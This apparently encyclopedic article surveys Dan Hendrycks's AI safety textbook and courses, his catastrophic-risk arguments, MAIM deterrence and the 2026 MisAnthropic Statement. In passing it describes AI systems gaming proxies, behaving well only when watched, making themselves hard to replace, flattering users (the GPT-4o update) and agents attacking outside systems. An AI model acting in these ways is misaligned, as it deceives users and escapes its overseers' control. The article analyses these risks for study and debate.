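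Alex could simply follow the theory he thinks most likely, and lie. That is easy, but it ignores how strongly the other theories object. He could also score the lie under each theory and take the weighted average. With Hendrycks's scores of +500, −1,000 and +100, the result is

0.6 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 10,

so Alex lies, though only just. If deontology's score were −1,050, the total would be −5 and he would tell the truth. Nobody knows how to put the theories on a common scale, and one that treats lying as infinitely bad would overrule all the others.

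The moral parliament avoids scores. Alex imagines 60 utilitarian delegates, 30 deontologists and 10 contractarians, who negotiate and then vote. The utilitarians would always win under majority rule, so Hendrycks recommends giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. The lie would have a 70% chance if nobody changed sides. Every faction then has a reason to bargain, since even a small minority might win. The delegates might agree, for instance, that Alex should withhold Jordan's location without lying.

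Hendrycks suggests that advanced AI systems could run such parliaments, using models trained to represent the different theories and keeping written records that people could inspect. Seats could also go to the people a decision affects, such as residents and commuters in a dispute over public transport. He sees this as a form of redundancy. An AI that followed only utilitarianism might use up resources creating happy digital minds at humanity's expense, but in a parliament the other delegates could object.

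He admits that choosing the theories and dividing the seats would be politically contentious, and that a parliament's recommendations would be hard to predict. The lottery seems a more serious weakness, because if the negotiations fail, Alex has a 30% chance of telling a murderer where to find his friend. In an AI that made 10,000 decisions a day, a faction with 1% of the seats that refused every compromise would get its way about 100 times a day. The protection against extreme acts therefore depends on the delegates bargaining well, which nobody can guarantee.

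The idea is only part of Hendrycks's argument in the chapter. He wants AI systems to obey the law at a minimum, and he tentatively suggests that they should promote wellbeing, with extra weight for people who are worse off.

### Omissions and reception

Hendrycks says in his introduction that he leaves out many present harms, including privacy breaches, misinformation, reduced social connection and environmental damage, because other authors already cover them well. He concentrates on new dangers from advanced systems that could be very large and sometimes irreversible. He does spend about eleven pages on fairness and bias and briefly discusses false information online, but a teacher who wanted to cover all of AI ethics would need a second book.

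The book opens with three endorsements. The most informative is by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, who calls the book the most comprehensive case that AI raises catastrophic risks and recommends it "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments". The other two are by Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger, who had both signed CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these show little more than that some respected researchers think well of it. Substantial independent reviews are hard to find.

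In the winter of 2025–26, a University of Freiburg seminar titled *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* worked through the textbook chapter by chapter.

### The courses based on the book

The first round of CAIS's online course ran from July to October 2024. Participants spent nine weeks on readings, lecture videos and small-group discussions with a facilitator, then four weeks on a project of their own. The course took about five hours a week, far less than ML Safety Scholars, and required no technical background.

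CAIS also looked for students outside computer science. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to join a round that began that November. The projects CAIS had picked out from earlier rounds in 2025 included one that tested a training method under adversarial attack and another that examined whether China might centralize its computing power.

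In June 2025, a CAIS program manager reported in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025) that the organization had taught more than 500 students with the book. That is about five times the intake of ML Safety Scholars, but much less is known about how these students fared. The figure does not separate those who finished from those who dropped out, and CAIS does not appear to have published test results, completion rates or a survey like Woodside's. Students who finish receive a certificate, and the prizewinning projects give some idea of what the best students could do, but neither shows much about what the typical student learned or whether anyone changed careers.

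In October 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks announced a shorter free Coursera course, *Introduction to AI Safety*, in the CAIS newsletter issue *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Hendrycks's website for the book describes the course as an abridged and updated version of the textbook. The course's three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing it. Machine ethics and safety engineering, which have long chapters in the book, do not have their own modules.

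## Hendrycks's views on catastrophic AI risk and the objections to them

The textbook's opening chapter grew out of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper for a general audience. The paper traces possible disasters to four sources: malicious use, in which somebody intends the harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes people into risks that none of them want; organizational risks, which are accidents at the companies and agencies that handle AI; and rogue AIs, which are systems that people can no longer control.

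*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks wrote with two co-authors, takes a risk-management approach, considering what could go wrong before it does. Some of its scenarios are more likely than others, and a few could not happen together, so the paper works better as a list of things to guard against than as a forecast.

### Four sources of catastrophe

In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what such a group could do with an AI that helps it design a virus. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, so if AI gave the same ability to 3 million people, the risk would be a hundred times higher.

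This assumes that the newcomers would be as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the people who already have the ability. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. An AI that could troubleshoot laboratory work would do more to help attackers overcome such failures than one that only supplied instructions. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers.

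Well-meaning people can cause the same harm. Suppose 20 research teams could each publish a risky biology model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Any one team can publish it however cautious the others are, so if they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Competition is harder to deal with. The textbook's prisoner's dilemma applies to armies as well as companies, since weapons that wait for human approval may lose to ones that act without it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, two officers on a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a third, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. Automated forces could escalate a war before anyone had time to object. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, all of which require rivals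 to trust or inspect one another.

Accidents can happen without an enemy or a competitor. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned against the launch. An AI developer could also ignore warnings from its own staff, leak a dangerous model or let thieves steal one. The paper proposes internal and external audits, several layers of defense and strong information security. This is probably the easiest part of the paper to act on, since other dangerous industries already use these measures.

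An AI might go rogue through proxy gaming, or because its goals drift as its surroundings change. It might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and behave well only while people are watching. Hendrycks and his coauthors have less to offer against this risk and mostly propose research, much of it covered in the course. They also advise against giving AIs open-ended goals or control of critical infrastructure until developers can show that this is safe.

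CAIS had published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk about three weeks before the paper. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or cause, so people who disagreed about both could easily sign it. It is good evidence that serious people were worried in 2023, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

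In 2023 Hendrycks put his probability of doom from AI above 80%, much higher than most estimates. That is a personal judgment, and a reader could accept every mechanism in the paper and still arrive at 5%, because the outcome depends so much on how well people respond.

### Natural selection among AIs

One reason for his pessimism is an argument he published in March 2023 as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It runs roughly as follows:

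1. Many developers build many AIs, and these differ in their traits (variation).
2. New AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what already works (retention).
3. AIs with some traits spread more widely than AIs with others (differential fitness).
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AIs, and the traits that help them spread become more common.
5. Under competition, selfish traits often help AIs spread.
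6. Unless people intervene, the most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and humanity could lose control of its future.

An AI can be selfish in this sense without having feelings. For example, an AI office assistant would be selfish if it stayed in use by making itself hard to replace, in a way that harmed its users.

Even a small advantage compounds. Suppose 1% of AIs have a selfish trait that makes them spread 10% faster than the others in each generation. The ratio of selfish to unselfish AIs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the two groups are equal after n generations, where 1.1ⁿ = 99. This takes about 48 generations and can happen even if nobody wants it.

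The first four steps are hard to dispute, but one objection to the fifth is that developers choose which traits survive. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), comparing AI development to domestication. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they reproduce, yet they became friendlier than wolves because people preferred friendly ones. If developers and customers prefer obedient AIs, obedience will spread. In the example above, a rule that cut the selfish AIs' growth by a tenth would reverse the result, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

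Hendrycks answers that competition limits the choice. A company that insists on a safer but slower AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Developers also select for what they can see, so they may be as likely to select an AI that hides a fault as one without it.

A case from April 2025 supports both Hendrycks's view and the objections to it. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, partly because the company had given too much weight to users' immediate approval in training. Selection had produced a trait that OpenAI did not want. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update within days because the flattery was obvious and only one developer had to act.

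Hendrycks also doubts that AIs would evolve to cooperate with people, as many animals do with one another. He argues that returning favors is worthwhile only while each side has something to offer, and an AI that did everything better than people would gain little from their help. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning about what could happen if people stop controlling which AIs spread, and it gives much less reason to think that people will stop.

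### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which they proposed a way for states to handle their AI race. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which Hendrycks was advising. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the idea that a state about to build superintelligence would threaten every other state, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. A state that expected this would hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable,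 the paper recommends that states make clear what would provoke an attack and build large data centers far from cities.

Deterrence would not stop terrorists, so Hendrycks and his co-authors add nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, and developers would guard their models against theft. The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. For the United States, this means adopting AI in the armed forces and making more chips at home in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

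The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made perhaps the most serious objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might let a rival advance with far fewer of them, and progress could be too fast for spies to follow. A state that misread the evidence might also attack a harmless project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point because a country can retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, so its threat still holds, while sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes building superintelligence. If a state's spies noticed 80% of dangerous projects and its saboteurs stopped 80% of those, 36% would still succeed. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might accept those odds.

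Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information. Intelligence services have many ways to watch the leading companies, such as hacking their communications, and a large project involves many people who could leak information. This argument is fairly convincing for today's companies, which are big and prone to leaks, but it would be less convincing for a small, secret government project in which AIs did most of the research.

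The 2025 paper also dismisses a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armies want the capabilities it would ban and that nobody could verify compliance. Hendrycks's call for a pause in November 2026 is compatible with this if governments inspect one another and enforce the pause, but his own objection would apply to a pause that relied on goodwill.

### Utilitarians as an insider threat

These arguments are about incentives, but in September 2026 Hendrycks turned to beliefs. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, he warned that total utilitarianism, a moral theory popular at AI companies, could lead its followers to risk human extinction. The theory judges an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of every being that can feel, whatever its species.

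Suppose a power station could support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 1 each or 10,000 conscious AIs with a wellbeing of 10 each. Total wellbeing would be 1,000 with the people and 100,000 with the AIs, so utilitarianism favors the AIs. Human survival has no value here beyond the wellbeing it adds. Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. He likens the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the stars in the Milky Way is at least ten million stars. But he is concerned about what a utilitarian would do if no compromise were available.

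Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep AIs under human control. An employee at an AI company who thought AIs would govern better and cared about the AIs' future happiness might release one anyway. He therefore calls utilitarian influence at these companies an insider threat, though he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

His evidence that such views are common is thin. He reports that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and that about 5% accept it because AIs would be fitter to survive. Both figures are estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, and they cover the whole profession, so they don't show how many people at any one company hold these views. Hendrycks also points to friendships and marriages between Anthropic's leaders and prominent effective altruists.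 These show that the company has close ties to the movement, but they do not show that its leaders are successionists, people who believe AIs should replace humans.

Hendrycks thinks it may make sense for the US government to block the influence of utilitarian insiders once AI can do more of the research itself. This remedy is drastic, and it is hard to see how officials would carry it out without judging employees' moral opinions. The moral parliament in his textbook is a milder safeguard because it would not exclude anyone.

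Readers sympathetic to effective altruism objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality just because he dislikes its implications. Slave owners also disliked the implication that they should free the people they enslaved. Hendrycks could fairly answer that everyone tests moral principles against particular cases, and that human extinction is a strong case. But disliking a conclusion doesn't show which premise is wrong. A utilitarian might avoid the conclusion by doubting that AIs can feel anything, or by expecting them to suffer. An AI with the wrong goals would not maximize anybody's wellbeing, so even a utilitarian successionist has a reason to want AI safety research to succeed.

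Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory in which people care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. A simple way to write it is

value to person i = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ · wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the wellbeing of individual j and cᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the connection. Utilitarianism sets every c to 1, and egoism sets c to 0 for everyone but oneself. If a mother's connection to her child is 0.9 and to a stranger 0.1, she would save her child rather than eight strangers, but not rather than ten.

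That matches common sense better than strict impartiality does. But in this simple form it doesn't rule out replacing humanity, because enough happy AIs could outweigh humanity even if each had a tiny weight. Critics also worry that Eigenism would justify prejudice, since many people feel closer to others of their own race, sex or nation. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. One critic replied that a table in the Eigenism paper gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If that reading is right, the theory departs from common sense too. Its defenders would need to explain which connections should count, and they couldn't rely only on how close people feel to each other.

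### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such systems could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while weakening its safety pledges, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

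Hendrycks signed the statement, and Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organized it. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS mentions only that it had joined the signatories, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

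The signatories are an odd coalition that includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist whom Hendrycks had quoted two months earlier as an example of a successionist. Open-source advocates who signed may object mainly to Anthropic's lobbying, and safety researchers to its pursuit of self-improving AI. The list shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but the signatories would probably not agree on what it should do instead.

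Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a careful company can improve the whole industry. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei told the audience at the company's stock market debut that an obsession with safety had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start, but neither statement was a direct answer to the charges.

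The most specific charge concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous it is. CAIS says that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic had cited the policy in its defense after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company describes it as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. A policy can do that and still be weaker than before, so this description doesn't refute the charge.

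The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. It is fair to hold Anthropic to its word, but its safety claims are a poor reason to think it more dangerous than competitors that promise less, some of which Hendrycks had been advising until that day. Nate Soares, a signatory who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more cautious. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is not sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. But he thinks a company that does so must also do everything it can to end the race.

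### Evidence on the main disagreements

Whether a careful competitor makes the race safer depends partly on what its rivals do. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks within about eight months, as one would expect in a race to the top. But Hendrycks would expect the loss of the pause commitments, which suggests that competition wears down even the company most publicly committed to safety. Nobody knows how the other developers would have behaved without Anthropic.

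The dispute over natural selection depends on how much control developers keep. Different companies' models vary widely in honesty on the MASK test, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But AI agents attacked outside companies in several incidents in 2026, and the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Such attacks show that control can fail, but they are weaker evidence of selfishness, because an agent may break into a system just to finish the task it was given.

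There is hardly any evidence for the claim about utilitarians beyond Critch's estimates. An anonymous survey of employees at the leading companies could at least show how many would accept human extinction for the sake of happier AIs. It would be much harder to find out whether any of them would act on that belief against the public's wishes.
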